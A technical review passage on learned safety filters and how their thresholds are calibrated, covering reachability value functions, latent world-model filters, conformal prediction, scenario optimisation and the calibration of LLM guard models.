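The example of a car braking in front of a wall shows how we can use this equation to find an error without being given the right answer. If the car has time to stop before the end time, V equals d − v²/8 and doesn't depend on t. At 2 m/s, the car's approach to the wall lowers V by 2 m each second. Near that speed, each extra 1 m/s lowers V by 0.5 m, so braking at 4 m/s² raises V by 2 m each second. These effects cancel, so H is zero and the equation holds.

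Now suppose the network has learned d − v²/10, which is 10 cm too high at this speed. Each additional 1 m/s lowers this estimate by only 0.4 m, so braking adds 1.6 m each second and H is −0.4. The left-hand side of the equation is −0.4 instead of zero, and training reduces that difference.

In each round of training, the program picks random states and times, calculates the network's slopes there, puts them into the equation and penalises any departure from zero. A constant function with a low enough value also satisfies the equation, so a second penalty applies at the end time, where V must equal the known margin g. Bansal and Tomlin train on the end time first and work gradually backwards, so the correct values spread to earlier times. They use sine functions instead of the usual ReLU units because a ReLU network consists of flat pieces and represents slopes poorly.

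The resulting score has the units of g, usually metres, but it covers only the period up to T. According to Bansal and Tomlin, the amount of computation needed depends on how complicated V is, not directly on the number of variables. They applied the method to a collision problem with nine variables and a narrow-passage problem with ten, both too large to solve on a grid.

If the network satisfied the equation everywhere, it would give V exactly, but training only makes the error in the equation small at sampled points. In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) warn that the learned V can differ substantially from the true V, and they use simulated runs to correct the learned V.

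Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, removed one source of error by changing the form of the network's output:

> V(x, t) = g(x) + (T − t)·N(x, t)

Here N is the trained network. At t = T the second term vanishes, so V equals the margin whatever the weights are. They also adapted the equation so that its solution can act as a control barrier function. In a simulation of three cars with nine variables, they compared this network with a barrier function trained by a more common method. Runs that started from a state scored as safe but ended in a collision made up 0.8% to 2.2% of the total for their network and 28% to 31% for the other. Both took about seven hours to train. Training on the equation therefore seems to work much better than training on the usual barrier conditions, at least in this one problem and with equations of motion that exactly match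 the simulator.

### The latent safety filter

There are no such equations for a bag of sweets, so the latent safety filter, which Nakamura and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a learned world model instead. The filter's margin function is a classifier on latents, trained with a hinge loss. Reinforcement learning with the discounted Bellman equation then produces V and the fallback policy.

The critic and actor train entirely on the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to spill or topple anything beyond what was already recorded. Each practice run starts from a recorded image, because an arbitrary latent might not correspond to any scene. In the car task, a run lasts at most 25 steps, to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the data.

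In simulation, the world model compresses each observation into 544 numbers. The real arm uses DINO-WM, a world model built on DINOv2, an existing network trained on a large collection of images. DINOv2 divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch with 384 numbers. A transformer predicts the next set of patches from the last three sets and the robot's actions.

For the simulated car, the world model learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving. When the researchers removed all right turns from the recordings, the new filter made false refusals, classifying states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

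In the block task, the controller was a policy trained with Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning method that itself uses a world model, and its training included a penalty for toppled blocks. The rival filter, SQRL, used the same world model and failure classifier, but its critic estimated the risk of failure and not the smallest margin. Each version ran from 50 starting positions:

| Version | Clean lift | Block toppled | Neither |
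|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With the latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter did best on both counts, but its lead was small in absolute terms. It toppled blocks in 10 runs, against 14 for SQRL at the looser limit, and chance could explain that difference. SQRL's collapse at the stricter limit is too large to be chance. The researchers conclude that their filter is less sensitive to its settings, but they report only one value of ε for this task, so the results don't show how the filter would perform at a stricter one.

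On the real arm, the filter first supervised a person controlling the gripper by hand. When the person took the bag by its closed end and pulled up sharply, the filter took over and kept the sweets inside. It only slowed the movement when the person moved the bag from side to side, and it did not intervene when they lifted the bag by its open end.

The same filter then supervised two policies trained on human demonstrations. One had learned from 100 careful lifts, and the other from 100 lifts by the closed end of a bag that the researchers had secretly sealed inside so that nothing could fall out. The careful policy dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it. When the badly trained policy spilled without the filter, it often lost around 85% of the bag's contents, compared with 24% in its worst spill with the filter.

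On the real arm, the researchers counted only spills and don't report how often the badly trained policy still lifted the bag with the filter on. They also state that the filter has no formal guarantee, because errors in the world model, the classifier and V can combine in ways nobody has yet worked out.

### LatentCBF and the saturated margin

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues did count completed lifts. They repeated the bag task with a policy that had learned both safe and unsafe grasps, in 20 runs from each of three starting positions. Without a filter, the policy spilled in 62% of runs and lifted the bag cleanly in 38%. A gate that switched to the fallback prevented every spill, but the policy still lifted the bag in only 38% of runs and stalled in the other 62%.

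A filter based on a control barrier function should do better, because it looks for an acceptable action close to the proposed one. But it needs a score that changes gradually to compare actions, and a hinge-loss classifier's score can jump from clearly negative to clearly positive at the edge of the failure set and change little on either side. The score must also stay within fixed limits for the discounted Bellman equation to have a unique solution, which flattens it further. Researchers call such a score *saturated*.

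V has the same problem because it is built from margins. Suppose the car's margin were +1 everywhere in front of the wall and −1 inside it. With no discount, V would be +1 wherever the car could still stop and −1 everywhere else. V would be the same five metres from the wall as at the last point where braking works. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.9 would not change the gate's decisions, so it would give the car no extra room.

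Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues prove a bound that links the two functions. Let L_g and L_V be the Lipschitz constants of the margin and of the discounted V, which limit how steep each can be. Let L_f limit how far apart two neighbouring states can move in one step under the same action. Then

> L_V ≤ L_g · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γ·L_f) }, provided γ·L_f < 1.

The proof compares two states a distance r apart. If V depends only on the present margin, their values differ by at most L_g·r. If V also depends on the next state, the difference is at most (1 − γ)·L_g·r from the present margins plus γ·L_V·L_f·r from the next states. So L_V ≤ (1 − γ)·L_g + γ·L_f·L_V, and solving for L_V gives the fraction in the bound.

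The upper bound shows only that a smooth margin is enough to make V smooth, although the researchers take it to show that a smooth margin is required. The condition is also demanding, because with γ at 0.995 it fails if neighbouring states can move apart by more than about 0.5% in a step. The researchers acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold in a world model's latents and that contact between objects can weaken the bound. Their experiments are better evidence for smoothing than the theorem is.

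Their method, LatentCBF, makes the margin smoother with the same safe and failed labels. It borrows a *gradient penalty* from Wasserstein GANs, a type of image-generating network. During training, the program picks a safe latent and a failed one, chooses a random point on the straight line between them, and measures how steep the margin is there. The penalty is

> average of (slope − β)²

where β is a small target slope, 0.1 in simulation and 0.02 on the real arm. Another term pushes the scores of safe and failed examples apart, and a hinge loss with c = 0 keeps the boundary at zero. The score now falls gradually as a latent approaches the failed examples. It is closer to a distance than before, but the distance is between latents, and equal steps between latents need not be equal steps towards a spill.

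LatentCBF also changes the critic's training data. In the earlier filter, the critic learned only from the actions of the fallback policy, which might never grasp the bag. At run time, however, it has to score the task policy's actions, including many it rarely encountered in training. LatentCBF therefore takes half of its training runs from each policy. At run time, it samples up to 7,600 actions and scores them all in about 10 milliseconds. It accepts those that preserve at least a set fraction of the safety the fallback would preserve, and executes the one most similar to the proposed action.

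In a simulated car task with two obstacles, the gradient penalty cut the margin's largest jump between consecutive steps from 1.2 to 0.17. The F1 score rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.991, but the share of failed states that scored as safe, the more dangerous kind of error, also rose, from 0.63% to 1.0%.

In this task, barrier filtering made the average correction to the car's steering 45% smaller with the penalty, but only 13% smaller without it, compared with a switching gate trained on the same margin. However, the penalty also made the switching gate's corrections larger, at 2.0 against 1.5. The barrier filter's corrections differed only slightly, averaging 1.1 with the penalty and 1.3 without it, with a wide spread in both. Over 100 runs, the barrier filter had no collisions with the penalty and collided in 3% without it, while the unfiltered car collided in 59%.

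The gain on the real arm is much clearer. LatentCBF lifted the bag cleanly in 80% of runs, stalled in 20% and never spilled. A barrier filter without the gradient penalty succeeded in only 38%, as did the switching gate that used the smoother margin, so neither change was enough alone. Most of the improvement came from the starting position where the unfiltered policy always spilled and LatentCBF always succeeded. In a separate test of a fixed unsafe lift, a version that had not trained on the task policy's actions moved erratically and spilled in 20% of runs.

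LatentCBF still stalled in 60% of runs from the third starting position. The researchers say its corrections sometimes moved the arm into situations the task policy had not learned to handle.

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum) reports a similar difficulty with flat or noisy scores far from the training data. It limits how sharply the network's output can change and adds a penalty that lowers the score as an action moves away from one that worked. This gives the recovery program a direction to follow, but it also means the score partly measures how closely an action resembles past successes.

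### Similarity to an example of failure

*AnySafe* instead measures how closely a state resembles failure. Its margin is the negative of the *cosine similarity* between the current latent and the latent of the operator's forbidden image. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The margin is −1 when the state matches the forbidden image exactly, and it rises as the scene becomes less like that image.

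Similarity between raw latents was a poor guide to distance from failure, since two images can look alike for reasons unrelated to the failure. The researchers therefore trained a small network, the projector, to keep only the relevant features. This is again regression on known distances. In a simulated car task, they calculated a target similarity for each pair of images from the car's two positions and trained the projector to match it. For the real arm, they used the objects' positions in the camera image.

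When failure was already unavoidable in the car task, the filter wrongly passed the state about 8% of the time with the projector and 48% of the time without it. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle did so about 4% of the time, so being able to choose the failure at run time made the filter somewhat less accurate.

*AnySafe* trains V on randomly chosen images from the recordings, treating each in turn as the failure, so that an operator can later specify the failure with an image. The tabletop experiment compared this filter with three ordinary latent filters, each trained for one forbidden region. When an operator supplied an image of a place between two of those regions, *AnySafe* detected the danger as the objects approached that place, but none of the fixed filters did. The method has been shown to work only for images like those in the world model's training data, and the projector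 needs position labels that may not exist for a spill.

The projector's score is graded, but it isn't proportional to distance. By the formula for the car task, positions 0.5 m apart have a margin of about −0.82, and positions 1 m apart have a margin of about −0.29. The first half metre raises the margin by 0.18 and the second by 0.53. If the failure set is everything within half a metre of the forbidden position, its edge is at −0.82, not zero. The researchers have to find that value from labelled pairs of images before the gate can use the score.

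## How is the threshold set from data?

For most learned scores, training does not determine which value of ε is safe. Engineers could set ε from a worst-case error bound, but nobody can compute a useful one for a camera-based detector. They can instead choose ε from recorded hazards so that the gate accepts at most a small share δ of new hazards, called the miss rate.

### Ranking hazards by score

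The usual tool is *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that works with any detector. It needs a set of n hazards that played no part in training, where a hazard is an action the gate should refuse. The engineers score every hazard with the finished detector, sort the scores and set

> ε = the k-th largest hazard score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down.

High scores indicate safety, so the detector's dangerous mistakes are the hazards with the highest scores. With 598 hazards and δ = 0.02, δ(n + 1) is 11.98, which rounds down to k = 11. If the 11th-largest score is 0.42, the gate accepts only actions that score above 0.42, which would still let through ten of the 598 recorded hazards.

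The limit on the chance that the gate accepts a new hazard comes from a ranking argument in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025). If a new hazard comes from the same source as the 598 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the combined ranking. The gate accepts it only if it ranks in the top 11, which has a probability of 11/599, or 1.8%. Ties can only lower this figure. The limit holds regardless of how accurate the detector is or how its scores are distributed.

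Some detectors score danger instead of safety, which reverses the rule. Engineers then take the 11th-smallest score as the threshold, and the gate accepts only actions that score below it. The direction is worth checking because a gate that used the 11th-smallest *safety* score as its ε would accept 98% of hazards.

The argument requires the old and new hazards to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable. The condition fails for successive camera frames from one spill, so 598 frames from six spills count as much closer to six hazards than to 598. It also fails when the new hazards are of a different kind from the old ones.

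The 1.8% is also an average over all the sets of 598 hazards that engineers could have collected. Once they have collected one set and fixed ε, the gate's own miss rate may be higher or lower. For independent hazards without ties, this rate follows a Beta distribution. In this example, it has about a 35% chance of exceeding 2% and a 5% chance of exceeding 2.8%. Engineers who want to be 95% sure of staying under 2% can use the 7th-largest score instead of the 11th, but the gate will then refuse more safe actions. The 1.8% is also an average over kinds of hazard, so the gate may miss a rare kind far more often.

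### How many hazards it takes

The rule works only if k is at least 1, which requires n to be at least 1/δ − 1. That is 49 hazards for a miss rate of 2%, 999 for 0.1% and 999,999 for one in a million. With fewer hazards, only a gate that refuses everything is sure to meet the limit.

With only the minimum number of hazards, the threshold is also sensitive to labelling errors. With 999 hazards and δ = 0.001, ε is the highest score that any of them received, so one perfectly safe recording mislabelled as a hazard may set ε so high that the gate blocks nearly everything. With 9,999 hazards, ε is the tenth-highest score, and a single bad label hardly moves it.

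Collecting this many failures is hard when they are rare. A robot that fails once in 200 runs needs about 200,000 runs to produce 999 failures. In the experiment with the bag of sweets, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 150 trajectories with spills. Even if they had kept all 150 out of training, they could not have guaranteed a miss rate below 1/151, or 0.7%. Ahmed and Begum's simulated scenes produced about 200 failures per task, enough to guarantee a miss rate of 0.5%. For an aircraft or a surgical robot, simulation may be the only acceptable source of failures. The guarantee then covers simulated hazards, and extends to real ones only as far as the simulator is realistic.

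### Learning from the moment a person says stop

When failures are scarce, keeping some out of training is expensive. Feldman and colleagues avoid this with a detector simple enough to calibrate on its own training examples. A person watches recordings of a robot and stops each one when it starts to look unsafe. The detector stores the last state of every stopped run, along with states from runs that nobody stopped. Its score for a new state x is

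> s(x) = squared distance to the nearest stored unsafe state − squared distance to the nearest stored safe state.

The score is low when x resembles a state at which the person said stop. To set the threshold ε, the program scores each stored unsafe state against the *other* unsafe states and takes the k-th largest result. This provably gives the same guarantee as calibrating on a separate set of unsafe states. With 25 stopped runs, δ can therefore be as low as 1/26, or 3.8%. Holding out ten of the 25 for calibration would have raised that minimum to 1/11, or 9.1%.

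The guarantee covers whole runs, even though the detector checks every step. Each failing run contributes exactly one hazard, the state at which the person stops it. An alert at that state is enough to count as a warning, so earlier alerts are not required. The chance that a failing run produces no alert is therefore at most δ, however many steps the run has. But because an alert that comes only at the stopping state counts as a success, the warning is useful only if the person stops the recordings early enough.

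In one simulation, a quadcopter flew across a room with four obstacles that its controller didn't know about, and crashed in 52% of runs. The researchers fitted the detector to 25 crashes with δ = 0.2, which allows up to 10.4% of all flights to crash without warning. In 50 test flights, the detector often raised an alert, and none of the flights ended in a crash. They repeated the fitting 20 times with new data and tested each version on 500 flights. The share of flights that crashed without warning stayed within the limit at every δ they tried.

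A second test used camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss it. The detector compared images after compressing each to 400 numbers, and the team tried four compression methods. All four kept the detector's average miss rate within the limit. Two versions of principal component analysis, a classical statistical method, raised fewer false alarms than either a neural network trained on the same small dataset or CLIP, a large image model trained in advance.

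Conformal calibration limits only how often the detector lets unsafe actions through. A detector that produced random numbers could also meet a 2% limit, by refusing about 98% of all actions, including safe ones. Engineers therefore have to measure false refusals separately, on safe examples, before they know whether the gate is usable.

The limit on misses also doesn't cover what happens after an alert. Feldman and colleagues connected the detector to a fallback that steered the quadcopter towards a previously recorded safe flight. With δ = 0.1, the crash rate fell from 52% to 14% in 50 flights. If every alert had led to a successful rescue, the crash rate would have been at most 5.2%. Over 500 flights at each setting, the rate came close to that theoretical limit. Forbidding the controller to enter the suspected unsafe region worked less well, with crashes in 32% of flights, because the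 altered controller made new mistakes unlike the recorded ones. The team also tested the fallback in 30 flights with a real quadcopter and reports that it improved safety.

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, applied the same method to flight testing, where pilots fly aircraft whose behaviour is still uncertain. In their simulated manoeuvre, the pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each. A flight fails if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor must give a warning at least 0.25 seconds before that. They simulated aircraft with random characteristics until they had 50 failures, then used the readings from 0.25 seconds before each failure as their hazards. A linear model uses the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead, and the detector scores this prediction.

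The monitor was built ten times, each time from a different set of 50 failures, and tested on 500 flights. Its miss rate stayed below the chosen δ, though δ can't be set below 2% with only 50 failures. It raised fewer false alarms than a version without the prediction step. A simpler monitor that checked only the predicted sideways acceleration did even better, but it requires knowing in advance that sideways acceleration is what matters. All the flights were simulated with a linear aircraft model. A quarter of a second of warning also leaves a human pilot very little time to react.

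The pilot would see the *conformal p-value*, a number between 0 and 1 that is roughly the share of recorded hazards that scored at least as safe as the present state. At 0.3, about 30% of recorded hazards scored this safe or safer. The p-value makes a score without units interpretable, but it isn't the probability that the flight is about to fail, which also depends on how common failures are.

### Correcting a learned value function

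With a good simulator, engineers can pick a state, run the fallback from it and see whether the system fails, rather than wait for hazards to occur. Lin and Bansal use such runs to correct DeepReach, which trains a network to approximate V from the equations of motion. They look for a threshold on the learned V above which nearly every state is safe.

The 2022 method draws a large batch of random states and simulates the learned fallback from each. If any runs fail, it raises the threshold to the highest score among their starting states. It then repeats the test on a new batch drawn from states above the threshold, and stops when no run in a batch fails. This is a form of *scenario optimisation*, in which engineers solve a problem for a finite random sample of cases and then bound the chance that the solution fails on a new case.

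Let v be the share of states above the threshold that may be unsafe, and q the chance that an unlucky sample makes the guarantee false. The batch size N must satisfy

> N ≥ (2/v) · (ln(1/q) + 1).

Lin and Bansal chose v = 0.001 and q = 10⁻¹⁶, which gives N = 75,683 states per batch. Reducing q adds few simulations because N grows only with the logarithm of 1/q, but halving v doubles N. If more than 0.1% of the accepted states were unsafe, a batch this large would almost certainly contain a failure.

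They first tried the method on a car with three state variables that had to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m. They deliberately stopped training the network after 8,000 rounds instead of 100,000. After four batches, the program set the threshold at 0.37 m, more than the obstacle's radius. With a fully trained network, the threshold was −0.0016, so the network's safe set had been slightly too small and the correction enlarged it. For three cars that had to avoid one another, a problem with nine state variables, the correction removed 26% of the states that the network had classified as safe. When the researchers simulated a million more states from the corrected set, about five led to a collision, far fewer than the thousand that the guarantee allowed.

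A single threshold for all states can be stricter than necessary for some of them. Most of the poorly trained network's dangerous errors occurred when the car was heading in one direction, but these errors raised the threshold for every direction. Lin and Bansal trained another network to predict where failures were likely, sorted the states into ten groups by its output and found a threshold for each group. The safe set grew by 35%, with the same guarantee.

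The method also has the weakness of calibration with k = 1, since one freak failure can raise the threshold a long way. Running more simulations makes this worse, because a larger batch is more likely to include a freak failure. In a later paper, Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, allow some failures and count them. If k of the N sampled states fail, the guarantee holds for any v that satisfies

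> the sum, for i from 0 to k, of C(N, i) · vⁱ · (1 − v)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ q.

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i states from N. The left-hand side is the chance of seeing at most k failures if a share v of the states were unsafe. When this chance is tiny, the true share is almost certainly below v. The researchers prove that conformal prediction leads to the same formula, which also determines the choice of the 7th-largest score in the example with 598 hazards.

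For the three cars, the method that tolerates no failures could certify 56% of the state space as 99.999% safe. Tolerating some failures lowered the guarantee to 99.974% but raised the certified share to 81%. In one example, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states failed, so with 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of the set they were sampled from is safe. When some failures are tolerated, more simulations help because they make the estimate of the failure rate more precise instead of pushing the threshold up.

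They then retrained the network on the simulated outcomes, penalizing overestimates of safety much more heavily than underestimates. With the guarantee set at 99.99%, this raised the certified share of the state space from 78.2% to 80.0% for the three cars and from 33.4% to 36.6% for a rocket landing. When they added no-go zones around the landing site, retraining raised the certified share from zero to 19%.

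Conformal calibration on recorded hazards limits the share of *hazards that the gate accepts*, while Lin and Bansal limit the share of *accepted states that are hazardous*. Suppose a gate accepts 2% of hazards and 90% of safe actions. If 100 of 10,000 proposed actions are hazardous, it accepts 2 hazards and 8,910 safe actions, so 0.02% of what it accepts is hazardous. If 5,000 are hazardous, it accepts 100 hazards and 4,500 safe actions, so the share rises to 2.2%. A limit on the hazardous share of accepted states therefore holds only for the mix of states in the sample. Lin and Bansal draw states at random from the whole state space, so their limit may not hold for a delivery robot that spends most of its day in narrow corridors.

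### Better networks and fewer simulations

Verification can only certify what the network has learned, so a better network leads to a larger certified set. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, give DeepReach estimates of V to learn from. For each sampled state, their program simulates 100 random action sequences, keeps the one that stays furthest from failure, varies it and repeats this ten times. The smallest margin along the best sequence is the estimate of V. The network trains on both these estimates and DeepReach's usual equation, and the program updates the estimates as the network improves.

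The table shows the share of the state space that the researchers could certify as 99.9% safe, with q = 10⁻¹⁶.

| Simulated system | State variables | DeepReach alone | With sampled estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone between floor and ceiling | 2, plus engine strength | 0% | 24.6% |
| Small racing car on a track | 7 | 0% | 76.1% |
| Quadcopter near a pillar | 13 | 71.3% | 93.7% |
| "Publisher-subscriber" test system | 40 | 38.2% | 97.1% |

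The drone problem is small enough to solve exactly. Its true safe set is 26.2% of the space, so the new method recovered nearly all of it. DeepReach alone recovered none, even though this is the simplest of the four systems. The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. The racing car also needed more data and training time than the quadcopter, which has almost twice as many variables.

Feng and colleagues then used the racing car's learned V as a filter for a controller trained by imitation. Without the filter, the controller left the track in all 30 runs, after 36 m on average. With the filter, it never left the track in 25-second runs and covered 187 m on average. Every run started inside the certified set.

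When each simulation is slow, the number of samples largely determines how long calibration takes. In *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026) choose the states to simulate instead of drawing them all at random. They concentrate on states where the learned V is close to zero, because errors about safety are most likely there. Their program updates its estimate of V after each simulation, so the corrected boundary can take a new shape, whereas a single threshold can only pick one of the contours that the original network learned.

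They tested this on a simulated race between two drones. The full problem has 12 state variables, but each test varied only two, three or four of them. The new method needed at most about 220 simulations, while the comparison with Lin and Bansal's methods used up to 1,000. The new method also balanced false acceptances and false refusals better, but its guarantee is much weaker. With two variables, its limit on the share of misclassified states was about 10%, against 5% for the method that tolerates no failures and 1% or less for the best version of the method that tolerates some. With four variables, the limits were 21%, 5% and 1.5%, respectively. The comparison is slightly unfair to the new method, since its limit also covers false refusals. Even so, a 21% limit is too loose for most safety purposes. The researchers also left out runs in which their method had not finished after 70 rounds.

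Such a percentage cannot be converted into a distance, however the samples are chosen. A region can fill 0.1% of the state space and still lie across a robot's usual route. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of mapping all the states a system can reach from a given starting region. It shows that an estimate can meet a limit on missed probability and still leave out a thin region far from everything it includes. To find every part of the reachable set to within a distance r, any method based on independent random samples needs a number of samples that grows, in the worst case, as (1/r)ⁿ for n state variables, so halving r with nine variables multiplies the number by 512. In the paper's experiments, choosing the samples cleverly reduced the number needed but did not change how fast it grew.

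### Repeated hazards

A miss rate of 2% applies to each hazardous proposal separately. If a controller makes 50 such proposals and the misses are independent, the chance that the gate misses at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. After 200 such proposals, the chance is 98%.

To keep the total risk over 50 hazards at 2%, engineers can divide it by 50 and set δ to 0.04%. This works even if the misses are not independent, because the chance of at least one miss cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. But it requires at least 2,499 calibration hazards, a hundred times as many as Feldman and colleagues had in their quadcopter test.

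Proposals a tenth of a second apart are rarely independent. If the detector overestimates safety in one camera frame, it will probably do so in the next, so misses come in clusters. It therefore makes more sense to count hazardous episodes, as in the limit for whole runs, than individual checks. Suppose a robot lifts 1,000 bags a day and would spill 5% of them without a gate, which makes 50 hazardous episodes. A gate that misses 2% of these lets through an average of one spill a day.

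A better controller would also reduce this number. If the robot would spill only 0.5% of the bags without a gate, the same miss rate would mean one spill every ten days. But the new controller would probably make different mistakes, so the engineers would have to collect new hazards to calibrate the gate, and each hazard would take ten times as many lifts to find.

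## When does the detector's score misstate the danger?

A threshold chosen by ranking past hazards limits misses even if the scores are meaningless. Designers can also treat the score as a literal estimate, accepting an action when the estimated risk of failure is below 10% or the estimated clearance is above 15 cm, but this works only if the estimate is accurate. No threshold can separate a safe action from a hazardous one with the same score.

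### Calibrated probabilities and distances

A detector that outputs a probability is *calibrated* if its scores match how often failure follows. For example, one in ten of the actions it scores at 10% risk should fail. To check this, engineers sort test cases into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share that failed.

For a distance, they compare predicted and true values, again separately at each predicted value. Errors near the gate's threshold matter most. If the detector predicts that a car will stop 5 m short of a wall and the true distance is 4 m, the gate still decides correctly. If it predicts 0.2 m and the true value is −0.1 m, a gate with ε set to 0.15 m accepts an action that drives the car into the wall. The second error is less than a third as large as the first, so the average error over all test cases can be high because of harmless errors or low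 despite dangerous ones.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) provides a rare measurement of what a detector's score corresponds to in physical units. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. The researchers ran gates with different detectors at the same ε of 0.3 and recorded the wax temperature when each gate intervened. The average was about 71 °C with a thermal camera, with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and about 69 °C with only a colour camera, with a standard deviation of 6 °C. The colour-camera gate intervened further below the limit on average, but the same score could correspond to very different temperatures between runs.

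### When a good average hides bad scores

The usual summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

> ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |accuracy − confidence|

Confidence is the average probability the detector assigns to its predicted labels, and accuracy is the share of those labels that are correct. A perfectly calibrated detector has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero.

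Suppose a detector scores 10,000 proposed actions. It gives 9,800 of them a 1% risk of failure, and 98 of these fail, as predicted. It gives the other 200 a 5% risk, but half of them fail. The detector underestimates their risk by 45 percentage points, but they make up only 2% of the actions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.9%. A gate that accepts any action with a predicted risk below 10% would accept all 200, and 100 of them would fail.

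Much recent work on this problem concerns *guard models*, which screen a language model's inputs and outputs. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) combined seven public benchmarks into one test, using about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. Six general-purpose language models and four dedicated guard models then decided which items to flag.

OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE (0.127) of the five general-purpose models that Hu ranks, but it also missed the largest share of harmful items (54%). Its ECE was 0.063 on benign items and 0.310 on harmful ones, a difference that can't be seen in the average. Llama-3.1-8B erred in the opposite direction, flagging 85% of benign items. Its ECE was 0.730 on benign items but only 0.030 on harmful ones.

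OLMo would look even better on real traffic, because most messages are harmless. If 5% of items were harmful, its overall ECE would be at most about 0.075 (0.95 × 0.063 + 0.05 × 0.310), but it would still miss just over half of the harmful items.

On benchmarks that did not overlap with their known training data, the dedicated guards were better calibrated than the general-purpose models, with a mean ECE of 0.13 compared with 0.205. They also raised fewer false alarms. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

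Besides expected calibration error (ECE), which is an average, *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of all cases that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. The paper's guard, LLaDA-Guard, hides some of the words in a message and measures how well a network can fill them in, first assuming the message is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. It chooses the label that gives the better fit. LLaDA-Guard had an ECE of 0.0875, against 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, and made fewer confident mistakes, but Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking harmful messages above harmless ones.

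### Rescaling cannot reorder

All six general-purpose models in Hu's test were overconfident. The standard remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant T:

> new log-odds = old log-odds / T

Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of held-out cases. A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. With T = 3, a risk of 99.9% becomes 91%, 95% becomes 73%, and 5% becomes 27%. Hu found that the best T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and that applying it cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

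Temperature scaling did not change any of the models' decisions. It divides every logit by the same positive number, which preserves their order and sign, so the riskiest action stays the riskiest and a risk above 50% stays above 50%. If engineers set the threshold by ranking hazards, they get the same gate with or without scaling. If they use a fixed limit of 10%, scaling does change which actions the gate accepts, but moving the limit would have the same effect. At a temperature of 3, a 10% limit on the scaled scores accepts the same actions as a 0.14% limit on the unscaled ones.

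Hu also tested whether confidence could identify the cases that most need human review. When a person takes over the half of the items on which Gemma-2-9B is least confident, the model's error rate falls from 17.3% overall to 8.4% on the rest. For OLMo, the model with the lowest expected calibration error, the error rate on the remaining half is still 24.7%. Temperature scaling can't improve these figures because they depend only on the order of the scores, which it doesn't change.

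A detector's best-calibrated score may not be its most useful one. Hu's models also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. For all six, these ratings were better calibrated than the model's internal probabilities, but those probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Rescaling helps least when nearly all scores share the same few values. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict with one that outputs only a label. A single temperature reduced the label-only guard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, the same saturation seen in margins trained with a hinge loss. When limited to flagging only 1% of harmless items, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones.

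A temperature fitted to one kind of data may also be wrong for another. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) fitted a temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to all the others, since many had no data set aside for fitting. This worked well for screening a language model's responses. For screening users' prompts, most guard models did better with *contextual calibration*, which measures a model's bias towards one label by giving it an input with no content, then corrects for that bias.

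### When hazards become more common

A well-calibrated detector can become badly wrong if the *base rate*, the share of proposed actions that are hazards, changes. Suppose engineers calibrate a detector at a site where 1% of proposed actions are hazards. If an action's features are equally common among safe and hazardous actions, they provide no evidence either way, so the correct score is 1%. At a second site, where 20% of proposed actions are hazards, an action with the same features has a 20% risk. But the detector still outputs 1% because its weights reflect the first site.

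Bayes' rule gives the size of the error in other cases:

> odds of failure = base odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more common the observed features are among hazards than among safe actions. At the first site, a score of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and the base odds are 1 to 99, so the likelihood ratio is 11. At the second site, the base odds are 1 to 4, so the same features give odds of 11 to 4, or a risk of 73%. A gate with a 10% limit would still accept these actions because the detector scores them at 10%.

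If engineers know both base rates, they can correct the scores by multiplying all the odds by the same factor, here 99/4, or about 25. This assumes that hazards look the same at both sites, and that safe actions do too. Like temperature scaling, the correction leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

Under the same assumption, a threshold set by ranking hazards needs no correction to keep its miss rate, because that rate depends only on the scores hazards receive. The number of misses still rises with the number of hazards.

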